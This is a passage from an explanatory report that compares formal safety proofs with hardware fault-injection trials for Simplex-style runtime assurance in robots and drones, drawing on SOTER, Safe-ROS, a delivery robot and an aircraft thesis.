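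The frameworks are difficult to compare because they have no common benchmark. Nesti and colleagues used the same model of robot as the Safe-ROS trials, the AgileX Scout Mini, but they measured how quickly the safe computer responded, while the Safe-ROS trials recorded only whether the robot stopped. A shared test would need the same track, faults and safety rule for every framework. It would also need runs without protection to show how many accidents the framework prevented and how much time it added.

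### What proofs and trials can each show

SOTER's theorem applies to every command the AC could issue within its limits, in every order and from every permitted state, which is more cases than any team has time to test. The delivery robot's fault-injection trials on hardware covered only one kind of wrong command, reversed steering, so repeating them would not test what happens when the AC suddenly accelerates.

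A trial can show that the premises of a proof are wrong. On the delivery robot, a look-ahead that was sufficient under ideal equations let the real machine stray more than ten metres. The crashes in SOTER's stress test also revealed a faulty premise, because the SC was late. Trials also measure the performance lost to safety measures, such as the 4 extra seconds on SOTER's course, which safety theorems don't predict.

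Vivekanandan's thesis lists three faults that show where the two methods overlap:

- The SC's original model could divide by zero for certain sensor readings. A proof that the program never performs an undefined operation would have caught this.
- The tool that generated C code from the model swapped two values used to calculate the aircraft's position. The model worked in Matlab, but the aircraft missed its route when the team tested the generated code. A proof that the code matches the model, like those from CopilotVerifier, could have caught this too.
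- The navigation sensor drew more current than an unpowered USB hub could supply. Its readings jumped around, and the controller's output became meaningless. No proof about the software would have found this, because the hub was not part of any model.

Zheng and colleagues argue that testing and verification before deployment cannot ensure that a robot encounters only what its designers anticipated, so they propose a Simplex layer to cover the remaining risk. The delivery robot shows that this layer also depends on what designers anticipate, since the designers of its DM had left out wheel slip.

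A proof identifies the worst case, which engineers can use to design a more demanding trial. For the wall robot, the worst case starts at 1.54 metres and should end with the robot at rest five millimetres from the wall. A team could stage this sequence in front of a foam wall and measure where the robot stops. A few runs would test the brakes, sensors and timing together where the safety margin is smallest. Randomly injected faults would rarely produce this situation.
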